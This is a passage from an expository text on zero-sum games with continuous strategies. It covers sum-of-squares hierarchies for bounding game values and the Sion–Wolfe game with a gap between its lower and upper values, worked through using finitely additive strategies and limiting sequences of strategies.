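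These optimal values need not approach the value of the game from one side, because each programme makes two approximations that push the result in opposite directions. It limits the degree of the sums of squares, which makes the constraint on the cap too strict, and it uses only some of the conditions that moments must satisfy, which makes Player II's set of strategies too large. A value from one level of the sequence is therefore not automatically a bound. Laraki and Lasserre give a condition on the ranks of certain matrices that shows when a level is exact and allows us to recover optimal strategies. If we instead fix a genuine strategy q, any sum-of-squares identity gives a valid bound on its cap, whatever the degree. The programmes grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree, and Laraki and Lasserre expected the method to work only for small and medium problems.

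In *Max-Min Bilinear Completely Positive Programs*, Gao, Tang and Yuan (2026) encounter the same two-sided error in games with quadratic payoffs and some yes-or-no choices. Their rank conditions again show when a level is exact, and they prove that every sufficiently high level passes the test under further assumptions. They apply the method to a version of Colonel Blotto.

Other certificates concern the form of the solution. If the payoff is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, both players have optimal pure strategies, so there is no need to search over mixed ones. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) uses sums of squares to establish such properties. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) cites work by Nie and Tang on polynomial games with any number of players. Under assumptions that hold for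 typical payoffs, their method uses semidefinite programmes to find an equilibrium or detect that none exists.

### Checking strategies when there is a gap

None of these methods can prove that a strategy is a security strategy when there is a gap, because they all require the cap to equal the guarantee. We can still prove it with a direct argument about all rivals, as in the Sion–Wolfe game, where the probability that the rival gives to [0, 1/2) was enough to choose the reply. This approach needs no new assumptions, but there is no general method for finding the right cases.

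Another option is to specify which player commits first. If Player I must announce p before Player II replies, Player II's plan is a rule R that assigns a reply R(p) to every p. For any ε > 0, Player II can choose a rule under which A(p, R(p)) ≤ g(p) + ε for every p. The new game therefore has value L, which agrees with Holzman's interpretation of the lower value.

The gap is gone, and the rule R is a single certificate that covers all rivals. But writing down and checking the rule takes the same work as the direct argument. Fixing the order shows that L is the right target for Player I, but doesn't make it easier to prove that p reaches it. Fixing the order is also appropriate only if one player actually commits first, for example by publishing an inspection policy. If the Sion–Wolfe players choose simultaneously, the game gives us no basis for choosing between 1/3 and 3/7.

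Enlarging Player II's strategy set can shorten the proof. In the Sion–Wolfe game, let Player II name a number "just below 1/2" with probability 1/3 and name 1 with probability 2/3. The first part is a finitely additive strategy, but only Player II uses one, so the order of averaging does not matter:

| Player I's action | Against just below 1/2 | Against 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 1/2 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |
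| x = 1/2 | +1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 < x < 1 | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| x = 1 | +1 | 0 | 1/3 |

No action earns more than 1/3, so one generalised strategy answers every rival.

We can turn this into an ordinary proof that doesn't need separate cases. Let qₙ be the strategy that plays 1/2 − 1/n with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. For any fixed countably additive p′, the expected payoff A(p′, qₙ) tends, as n → ∞, to the average of the last column under p′, which is at most 1/3. So p′ cannot guarantee more than 1/3.

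Yet the cap of every qₙ is 1, because a number between 1/2 − 1/n and 1/2 beats both of Player II's numbers. In the two-row game and the normal-mean problem, each certificate gives a bound that holds for all rivals, and those bounds converge to the value. Here, qₙ defeats any given rival once n is large enough, but no single n works for all rivals.
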